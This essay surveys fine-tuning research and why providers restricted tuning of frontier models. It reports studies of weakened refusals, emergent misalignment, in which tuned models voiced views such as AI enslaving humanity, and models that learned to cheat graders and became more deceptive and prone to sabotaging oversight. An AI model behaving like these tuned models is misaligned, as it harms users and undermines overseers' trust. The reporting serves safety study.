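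When successes are counted over hundreds of attempts, some of them will be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds gains from reinforcement learning at every value of $k$. But luck cannot explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that their models had solved in one set of school-level mathematics. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the earlier result in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve.

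The choice of problems may matter more than the guessing. Qwen's developers had probably trained it on a lot of mathematics and code, which would leave little for reinforcement learning to add. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models, with 100 million weights each, from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The problems in the first stage of training required between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths, and accepted a solution only if every step was correct.

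On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the score for the first attempt but not for 128 attempts, as in the Qwen experiments. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised the score for 128 attempts by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems far beyond the base model's range produced no such gain.

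Familiarity with the subject matter had a similar threshold. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as a story about zoo animals or one about teachers. Later reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to a setting if 1% of the first-stage data used it, but not if 0.1% or less did.

Both failures come from a lack of successful attempts, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore produce no training signal. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found the same obstacle in three small models that could reliably carry out each step of a task. Some of them still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a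 modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

These results are fairly consistent. Reinforcement learning can combine a model's existing skills into solutions it would almost never have found, but it needs a few successes to start from. Suppose the insurer's model can spot rust in a photograph and can apply a clause about earlier damage, but never connects the two. RFT alone would probably fail, but a few dozen worked examples might be enough to make it succeed. Google and Amazon let customers combine supervised tuning and RFT on one model, and this option may therefore have expanded what customers could achieve more than RFT alone did.

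How much of this applies to the commercial base models is less clear. Yue and colleagues started their mathematics runs from models that had received no reinforcement learning, whereas o4-mini was already a reasoning model when customers began to tune it, so its developer may already have made some of the easy gains. But an insurer's policy clauses are surely less familiar to o4-mini than competition mathematics, so it may have more left to learn about them.

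### Generalising beyond the training data

A customer also needs a tuned model to work when its task changes. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model was trained to give directions such as "north" and tested on giving directions such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

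Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised training, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates under the changed rules, measured per step for navigation.

| Task | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
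| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% would be a serious problem for a business. If the insurer changed a policy rule and put the new version in the prompt, a model tuned on old decisions might keep applying the old rule.

Changes to the pictures had similar effects. When the researchers trained the model on street views of New York and tested it on routes in other cities, reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

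In the reinforcement runs, the model got feedback from a checking program on what was wrong with each answer and could try again, an advantage that a customer's job might lack. In the text version of the card game, the gain under new rules was 6 points with ten rounds of checking but only half a point with one. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the researchers left out the initial supervised training, because the checker could not score the model's rambling answers.

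Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some experiments make supervised tuning look worse than it is because training stops too early. They trained an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions and tested it on other subjects as training went on.

| Test | Before | After 20 steps | After 640 steps |
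|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

Early in training, the model wrote very long solutions but made poor use of the length. After eight passes through the data, its solutions were shorter and much more often correct. A customer who tested only an early checkpoint would have concluded that supervised tuning on mathematics damages all other abilities.

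The improvement depended on the model and the data. The smallest Qwen3 model in the study, with 1.7 billion weights, got slightly worse even at mathematics after training on the same file, falling from 58.9% to 56.2% on one test. When the 14-billion-weight model trained on the same questions with short human solutions of mixed quality, its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. An insurer whose adjusters left terse or incomplete notes has reason to worry that training on them could also make a model worse.

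Ren and colleagues also compared supervised tuning with GRPO on the same model, questions and number of updates. Supervised tuning did better on all five reasoning tests, scoring 66.0% against GRPO's 19.7% on competition mathematics and 55.1% against 44.0% on programming. The worked solutions used for supervised tuning came from a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, so the smaller model could pick up some of its skill, while under GRPO it learned only from its own attempts. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that supervised tuning is better in general.

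Other comparisons are as divided as Jesson's three tests on OpenAI's own service. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that ordinary supervised tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data are suitable, while *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning does consistently better in legal translation. The better method seems to depend on whether a customer has good worked answers. Supervised tuning on such answers is cheap and can teach the model skills it lacks. A customer who doesn't have them must rely on the model's own attempts and a good grader. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so a customer who wanted complete worked solutions would have to write them or take them from another developer's model.

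### Weaker refusals

Tuning can also change behaviour that customers did not intend to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that even very small sets of harmful examples could weaken the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless data also weakened them, but less. The researchers tuned the model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, before OpenAI had described any tests of finished tuned models.

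Experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning carries its own risk. The researchers gave their tuned models harmful requests compiled by Qi's group and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on the same mathematics questions and final solutions, without the exploratory reasoning.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Fully harmful answers | Answers in which the model justified complying |
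|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After mathematics without the reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| After mathematics with the reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Both files contained only mathematics, so the reasoning must account for most of the increase. Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards it tended to begin with a warning, find a justification for answering while it reasoned, and then answer. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and now treated its own reluctance as one.

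The experiment used a base model that had not gone through the safety training a commercial chat model receives, so it does not measure how well such training would withstand fine-tuning. But it is another case in which a file that no data screen would stop caused damage.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. Unlike a loss of refusals, the effect can produce harmful answers without a harmful request. As outsiders, the researchers could tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service. They also reproduced the effect in open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as Nature Asia reports.

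The training data was 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese-language press summary, the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. The tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers to requests for philosophical reflections included claims such as that AI should enslave humanity, and its answers to other questions sometimes contained harmful or violent advice. The researchers had chosen questions that might bring out such answers, so the rate in everyday use would presumably be lower.

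*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, describes two control experiments that help explain the cause. The effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code but the requests presented it as educational material. The second control shows that insecure code alone is not enough to produce the effect. The model apparently learned what sort of assistant would give a harmful answer to an innocent request.

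Other groups soon found the effect in much smaller open models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues produced models with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix, the smallest LoRA adapter possible, so a provider could not prevent it by capping adapter size.

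Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, put models through repeated cycles of misaligned and corrective training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers afterwards.

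*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately in eight open-weight models tuned on thirteen datasets. Two tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour can misbehave in entirely different ways. A provider that blocked only models above some total score could therefore approve one that was dangerous in one respect and harmless in all the others. OpenAI avoids this mistake by setting a threshold for each category in its release test, though the categories cover harmful content more than malicious intent.

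### OpenAI's experiments with wrong answers and faulty graders

Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI and had internal access to its models, including versions that customers could not tune. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and scored the tuned models on 44 questions. Their standard was stricter than the original study's, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

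Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the sets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice recommended crime to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. In files that mixed right and wrong answers, 25% wrong health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, whereas it took 75% insecure code.

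These proportions make the finding relevant to careless customers as well as malicious ones. If a quarter of the insurer's old refusals were unjustified, its training file would contain a similar share of wrong answers. Nobody has shown that wrong insurance decisions have the same effect as wrong medical advice, and an adjuster's mistake may look less like bad faith. The insurer would still have good reason to test its model on questions unrelated to claims.

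The researchers then repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. For each field, they wrote two model graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. Models trained with the faulty graders became increasingly misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so the researchers assessed each model at the last checkpoint where fewer than 5% of its answers were incoherent. At those checkpoints, they found significant misalignment in many of the fields.

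A grader returns only one number per answer, which gives a model much less information about how a bad assistant writes than a file of 6,000 bad answers does. Both kinds of training had the same broad effect, which suggests that the model already contained something like a malicious character and that training only brought it out. Some of the models' reasoning supports this. Models rewarded for wrong answers referred to themselves as an alternative persona, such as a "bad boy", far more often than models rewarded for right ones.

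Wang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's "helpful-only" versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini, which never received the safety training that teaches models to refuse. Supervised tuning made the helpful-only GPT-4o about as misaligned as the ordinary version, but reinforcement learning made the helpful-only o3-mini substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. The researchers attribute this to the model training on its own answers in reinforcement learning, which gives its initial behaviour more influence on what it learns. Customers of OpenAI's RFT service always start from a safety-trained model, which should give them some protection against a badly written grader.

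Customers are more likely to write a grader that a model can cheat than one that deliberately rewards wrong answers. OpenAI's preliminary tests of the first case gave a milder result. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed no misalignment on the 44 questions, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Mako's staff found seven ways their model cheated during training, so this is a realistic danger for users of RFT.

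OpenAI ran all of these reinforcement experiments internally on o3-mini, a model it did not offer for RFT. They show how a faulty grader can affect a reasoning model, but not how often the commercial service's checks would catch the resulting model.

### Detection and reversal

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The most influential one responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the tuned models reduced them.

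Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in one area, such as cars, can also change its behaviour in others. A plausible explanation is that its original training data included the words of many kinds of characters, and fine-tuning makes the model more like a malicious one. This lowers the training loss by making bad advice more probable, but it also makes the character's other behaviour more probable.

The feature may also be useful as a warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. A provider could add a measurement like this to its release check because it holds the weights, but customers and outside researchers who tune the model through the service can't make such a measurement.

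Further training reversed most of the misalignment. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, from a single ambiguous answer. Tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level even after 180 steps. The model tuned on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one tuned on secure code, so unrelated good examples mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects.

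In experiments by Rao and colleagues, rapid realignment of this kind largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length. This probably casts more doubt on the recovery with health advice, which differs from code in form as well as content, than on the recovery with secure code, which answered the same kind of request. In any case, a customer whose model had gone wrong would be safer starting again from the base model with corrected data, since further tuning also needs good examples but leaves the bad training in place.

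### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Each experiment above tests a particular modification. OpenAI tried to find the most dangerous modifications possible for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Anyone can train these models on their own machines, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a skilled and malicious user could make them.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff acted as that user before releasing gpt-oss. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The model could browse the web for the biology tasks and worked as a coding agent on the cybersecurity exercises. The researchers then compared its results with those of other open and closed models.

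The tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the capability level its safety policy treats as a serious risk in these fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what users could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to the decision to release the models.

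In the notation used earlier for open-weight models, $M_{\text{own}}(b)$ contains every version of gpt-oss that someone could train on machines they control. If $c(m)$ is the dangerous capability of a version $m$, and $\hat m$ is the most capable version that OpenAI's team managed to produce, then

$$c(\hat m)\;\le\;\max_{m\,\in\,M_{\text{own}}(b)} c(m)$$

OpenAI measured what the model could do after the company's own tuning to estimate the most it could do after tuning by outsiders. The estimate is close only if no outsider can tune the model much better than OpenAI did. That was a reasonable assumption in August 2025, since OpenAI used its own training software and expertise, which few attackers could match. The assumption becomes less reliable as training methods improve, and OpenAI cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

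The study also measured what a tuned model could do, not what it was inclined to do. Emergent misalignment could make a model malicious without making it better at biology, and the comparison with o3 would not show that change.

A provider could run the same kind of search on a closed model before opening it to tuning. The search would be smaller because it would need to cover only the jobs the service accepts, and the provider could repeat it whenever it added a training signal or raised a limit. If customers later found something worse, the provider could still withdraw the tuned models because it hosts them.

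## Which frontier models were closed to tuning, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually did not let customers tune their strongest models. The table below compares the strongest model each company had fully released at the end of each year with the strongest one its customers could tune. The 2026 rows are as of early December. SFT means training on example answers, DPO means training on preference pairs, and RFT means training on a grader's scores.

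| Year | Company | Strongest fully released model | Strongest model open to tuning | Methods | Who could tune it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | SFT | Developers generally (GPT-4 in an experimental programme) |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | None | – | – |
| 2023 | Google | PaLM 2 | PaLM 2 (text-bison) | SFT, human feedback in preview | Google Cloud customers |
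| 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | GPT-4o | SFT, DPO | Paid tiers (o1 family by RFT in a research programme) |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | Amazon Bedrock customers, in one region |
| 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | SFT | Google Cloud customers |
| 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 family | o4-mini | RFT | Verified organisations (GPT-5 for selected customers) |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | SFT | Amazon Bedrock customers, in one region |
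| 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SFT | Google Cloud customers |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-4.1 | SFT, DPO | Active existing customers |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | None known | – | – |
| 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | SFT | Google Cloud customers |

Microsoft made GPT-6.2 Astra available on Azure on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). Google Cloud added Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and fully released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day. "None known" for Anthropic is based on AWS's July list of tunable models. The only Claude model on that list has since been retired in the one region where customers could tune it.

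The gap was widest at Anthropic, which never let ordinary customers tune anything but its smallest Claude 3 model. At the end of 2025, that model was about twenty months older than Claude Opus 4.5, and a year later customers apparently could not tune any Claude model. The best OpenAI base model that customers could tune in December 2026 dated from April 2025, nineteen months before GPT-6.2 Astra. Amazon similarly opened Nova 2 Lite to reinforcement tuning but not the more capable Nova 2 Pro.

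Where tuning did come, customers waited anywhere from no time at all to nearly eight months after a model's release:

| Model | Wait for general access to tuning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None |
| o4-mini | About three weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 days |
| GPT-4o | 99 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 123 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Nearly eight months |
| o1 | Never, in 22 months |
| o3 | Never, in 20 months |
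| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never, in about 17 months on Bedrock |
| GPT-5 | Never, in 16 months |

Customers waited longest to tune Claude 3 Haiku, one of the weakest models in the table, so the wait did not depend simply on a model's strength. The last four models were retired or close to retirement without general access to tuning. OpenAI scheduled shutdowns for o1 on 23 October 2026 and for o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December. AWS removed Claude Sonnet 4 from Bedrock in most regions on 14 October.

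OpenAI let selected customers tune GPT-4, the o1 family and GPT-5, and Amazon's specialists helped SK Telecom tune Claude 3 Sonnet. The providers could therefore train custom versions of these models, but they chose not to sell that training to everyone.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as a counterexample

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to the pattern. It was still Google's most capable model when Google opened tuning to its cloud customers generally in August 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were earlier exceptions. GPT-4o was OpenAI's strongest model when tuning opened on 20 August 2024, and remained so until OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. Gemini 1.5 Pro was Google's strongest fully released model when customers could first tune it in September 2024.

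Google let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro only on example answers, with a smaller maximum adapter size than on 2.5 Flash. This supervised tuning does not train the model's thinking. OpenAI instead let selected customers train GPT-5 on scores (reinforcement tuning), which changes its reasoning. None of these companies fully released reinforcement tuning on its strongest model.

Google had not opened a newer Pro model to tuning by late November 2026. It released Gemini 3 Pro only as a preview in November 2025, and the successor it was selling a year later was still named gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Google had not opened earlier Gemini models to tuning before their full release, so 3.1 Pro may have stayed closed because it was a preview rather than because it was strong.

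It is also not yet clear whether Gemini 4 will stay closed to tuning. Google fully released the first model in the family, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. By 23 November, Google Cloud had announced no tuning for either, but Argon had been out for only 41 days and Carbon for 13. Customers waited longer than that for tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro (52 days) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (79 days).

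### How OpenAI closed its service

OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026 that it was winding down self-service tuning. OpenAI set out the closure in stages:

- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a tuning job lost the chance to start one.
- On 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs.
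- On 14 January 2027, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down, along with all the models that customers tuned from them.

The July rule excluded some real users from retraining their models. If the insurer had tuned a model for storm damage and used it only in winter, it would have lost the right to retrain the model but could have kept using it.

Reinforcement tuning ended before the rest of the service. On 22 April 2026, two weeks before the closure notice, OpenAI announced that o4-mini and its tuned versions would shut down on 23 October. By November o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so it evidently shut down on schedule. It was the only model that OpenAI made generally available for customers to train on scores. A few customers could also train GPT-5 this way, and that model is due to shut down on 11 December. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5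 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, babbage-002 and davinci-002 were also due to shut down on 23 October.

In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer called the shutdown date for o4-mini the first sign that fine-tuning was doomed, and expected six months' notice before GPT-4.1 was shut down. OpenAI gave three months' notice on 14 October 2026. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it did not mention any such concern about the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

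OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that shut down in January. Customers can't tune it, because OpenAI is adding no new models to the fine-tuning service while it closes (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The insurer would have to put its rules and a few old claims into the prompt and check the results on the claims it held back.

### Microsoft's later dates

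Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI's models through Azure on its own schedule. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), posted on 26 February 2026, said existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September. New customers had until 31 March to join. The post described Microsoft as the only provider that would offer this training from April.

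By May, Microsoft had postponed the dates again. Existing customers can now train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least 1 April 2027, and the three GPT-4.1 models until at least 14 April. They can run the tuned models until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI switches off its own customers' tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft allows training of o4-mini until the base model retires, and will run tuned versions for a year after that.

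In the same month, Microsoft listed reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as in private preview, and supervised and preference tuning of GPT-4.1 as generally available. It also offered a preview of supervised tuning for four open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's closure of its own service therefore did not immediately end hosted tuning of its models.

### Better instruction-following

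OpenAI gave its reason in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI likewise says in its GPT-5.5 guide that the model interprets prompts literally and thoroughly.

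This explanation fits what customers used tuning for. In April 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's list of the most common uses included writing better code in a particular programming language, summarising text in a set format and personalising content. A stronger model can do much of this from a prompt. GPT-5.5 would also probably need less training than GPT-3.5 Turbo did to fill in the insurer's claims form correctly.

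But OpenAI's choices could also have reduced demand for tuning. It never opened GPT-5.5 to general tuning, so customers in early 2026 had to choose between a tuned GPT-4.1 and a prompted GPT-5.5. Many would choose GPT-5.5, even if a tuned version of it would have been better than both. A fall in tuning of old models therefore does not show that customers lacked interest in tuning new ones. OpenAI published no figures on either.

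Some customers still needed tuning. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer explained that they used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters, and that a prompt with retrieved documents did not produce a consistent personality. OpenAI warns that GPT-5.5 is concise and direct by default and may need explicit guidance on personality and warmth. Whether a prompt can provide enough guidance probably depends on the task.

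*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) also points out that the large laboratories train their models to work well inside their own harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and other software around a model. This may make the models harder to use in someone else's harness. If so, better general abilities would reduce the need for tuning in some products and increase it in others.

Better instruction-following is also a weak explanation for Google's decisions. Google's newer models presumably follow instructions better too, yet it opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning six months after OpenAI announced it was closing fine-tuning.

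### Cost and demand

On cost, OpenAI said only that prompting had become cheaper for customers. Others suspect that OpenAI's own costs mattered too. A developer in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the closure was meant to save money, and another in the longer forum thread thought OpenAI had given up on tuning until it had computing power to spare.

Tuned models can be expensive to keep even when each adapter is tiny, because the provider has to keep the base model running for them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that running it costs $1,000 an hour regardless of how many requests arrive. If customers send 990,000 requests an hour to the untuned model and 10,000 to tuned versions, the fixed cost is a tenth of a cent per request. Once the users of the untuned model have moved to a newer one, only the 10,000 tuned requests remain, and the fixed cost rises to ten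 cents each. The problem grows with every old base model that a provider keeps for its tuning customers.

Microsoft's pricing may help explain why it could keep offering fine-tuning for longer. Its customers pay an hourly hosting fee for each tuned model they deploy, whether or not they use it, and Microsoft deletes any deployment that goes unused for 15 days. OpenAI charged by the token, so it bore more of the cost of hosting rarely used models.

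Some evidence also suggests that computing power was scarce. 智东西's *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions on 10 September 2026, after demand for GPT-6 Astra surged. A shortage would give OpenAI a reason not to spend processors on old models. But OpenAI stopped these sales four months after the closure notice, and it has not connected the two decisions.

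The evidence on demand is mixed. OpenAI called GPT-4o tuning one of its most requested features in August 2024, but by May 2026 it saw fewer uses for tuning. Microsoft reported growing demand after its Ignite conference in November 2025, especially for agents that had to be fast, cheap and good at choosing tools. It cited Docusign, whose tuned models cut the cost per document by more than half and ran twice as fast. Neither company's account is neutral, because Microsoft was promoting its tuning service and OpenAI's email defended its own decision.

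Both companies could be right if only a few customers still tuned models, but did so on a large scale. davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which is an average of more than a billion tokens each. In April 2024, OpenAI had counted thousands of organisations tuning its models.

Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, saw a similar split. In his view, a few firms, such as Cursor and Cognition, were training models more than ever with their own staff and processors, while everyone else now improved the software around the model. Cognition had earlier trained an agent through OpenAI's service. A self-service product loses both groups if the most committed customers move to their own machines and the casual ones go back to prompting.

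Tuning was also hard to do well. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, told his followers that it worked but was too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and customers. Jesson's tests partly support this, since reinforcement tuning did worse than supervised tuning on two of the three tasks. Such results might discourage a customer from paying for another job.

Cost and weak demand are a better explanation for why providers closed old models than for why they withheld new ones. A large model costs more to train and run, but a provider can charge more for it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Neither Anthropic nor Google has given cost as its reason for keeping a model closed.

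### Short model lifetimes

A tuned model is worth less if its base model will soon be retired. The tunable version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down in January. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months by its shutdown, and GPT-5 only 16. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.4 nano, a small model released in March 2026, after less than 13 months. If customers had waited as long to tune it as they did to tune GPT-4o, they would have had about nine months to train, test and use a tuned version.

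Replacing models frequently also makes more work for the provider, which has to adapt and test its tuning service for each new one. Google seems to have avoided some of that work by not offering tuning for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

However, each provider decides how long to keep its models. OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 to tuning on the day of its release, so customers do not always have to wait months to tune a new model. A provider can also keep tuned versions running after it retires their base model. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch, and it retired the standard version of the August 2024 GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, but customers can still run their tuned copies until October 2027.

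Short lifetimes explain the lack of tuning access most convincingly for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released as a preview in February 2025 and shut down that July. The explanation is less convincing for o1, which stayed on sale for 22 months without general access to tuning.

### Hidden reasoning and copying

A provider might also fear that customers would use tuning to extract what a model had learned. A competitor could use a model's full reasoning as training data, and OpenAI shows only summaries of it. In theory, a customer could write a grader that rewards answers for including every step of the working, which would train the model to include its hidden reasoning in its answers.

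OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not said that they closed a model to tuning to keep its reasoning hidden, and OpenAI's service for o4-mini suggests that the risk of exposing it was manageable. For more than a year, customers trained the model's reasoning while OpenAI withheld the full text of that reasoning from them and their graders. A customer might still have trained o4-mini to reveal the text in an answer, but OpenAI evidently accepted that risk.

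Hidden reasoning can help explain which tuning methods a provider offered. Customers who never see a model's full reasoning cannot easily write examples of it. Google's supervised tuning leaves out the thinking, so Google could open Gemini 2.5 Pro to tuning without asking customers to write out reasoning or showing them the model's own.

Closing the tuning service would not stop a competitor from copying a model by training another one on the untuned model's replies. GPT-4.1 also has no hidden reasoning, so a wish to protect hidden reasoning does not explain why its tuning ended.

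### Assessing tuned versions for danger

A provider can test a model's weights before release, but customers who can tune the model can produce many other sets of weights. OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a document on the model's safety, that it tests the model without its usual filters to make sure the underlying behaviour is acceptable. Those results apply to the model as OpenAI trained it. A customer who changes the weights may change that behaviour, as the experiments on lost refusals and emergent misalignment show.

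OpenAI's customers had already trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. An automated test for 13 kinds of harmful content is practical at that scale, but a thorough assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is not, because it needs specialists and long trials with tools. Searching once per base model for its most dangerous fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, would take less work, but the margin for error shrinks as base models get stronger.

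This is a plausible reason to limit GPT-5 tuning to selected customers, since a provider can examine a few projects closely. OpenAI came close to giving this reason in November 2023, when it said it would widen access to GPT-4 tuning as the "quality and safety" of that tuning improved. It has not said the same about o3 or GPT-5. Anthropic gave no reason for leaving out Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus.

The companies also make their own variants with different limits for some customers. Google Cloud offers versions of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity, but only to customers on an approved list. OpenAI has a preview cybersecurity model based on GPT-5.5. Making the variant itself lets each company assess one model before release and decide who may use it. Security firms get a more suitable model this way, but it doesn't help the insurer, whose needs are less common.

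Danger alone probably doesn't explain why other frontier models were closed to tuning, since Google judged that it could let customers train Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, on their own examples. The limits on the tuning method may have reassured Google, but capping the size of adapters gives little protection against simple harmful changes, and supervised tuning alone was enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

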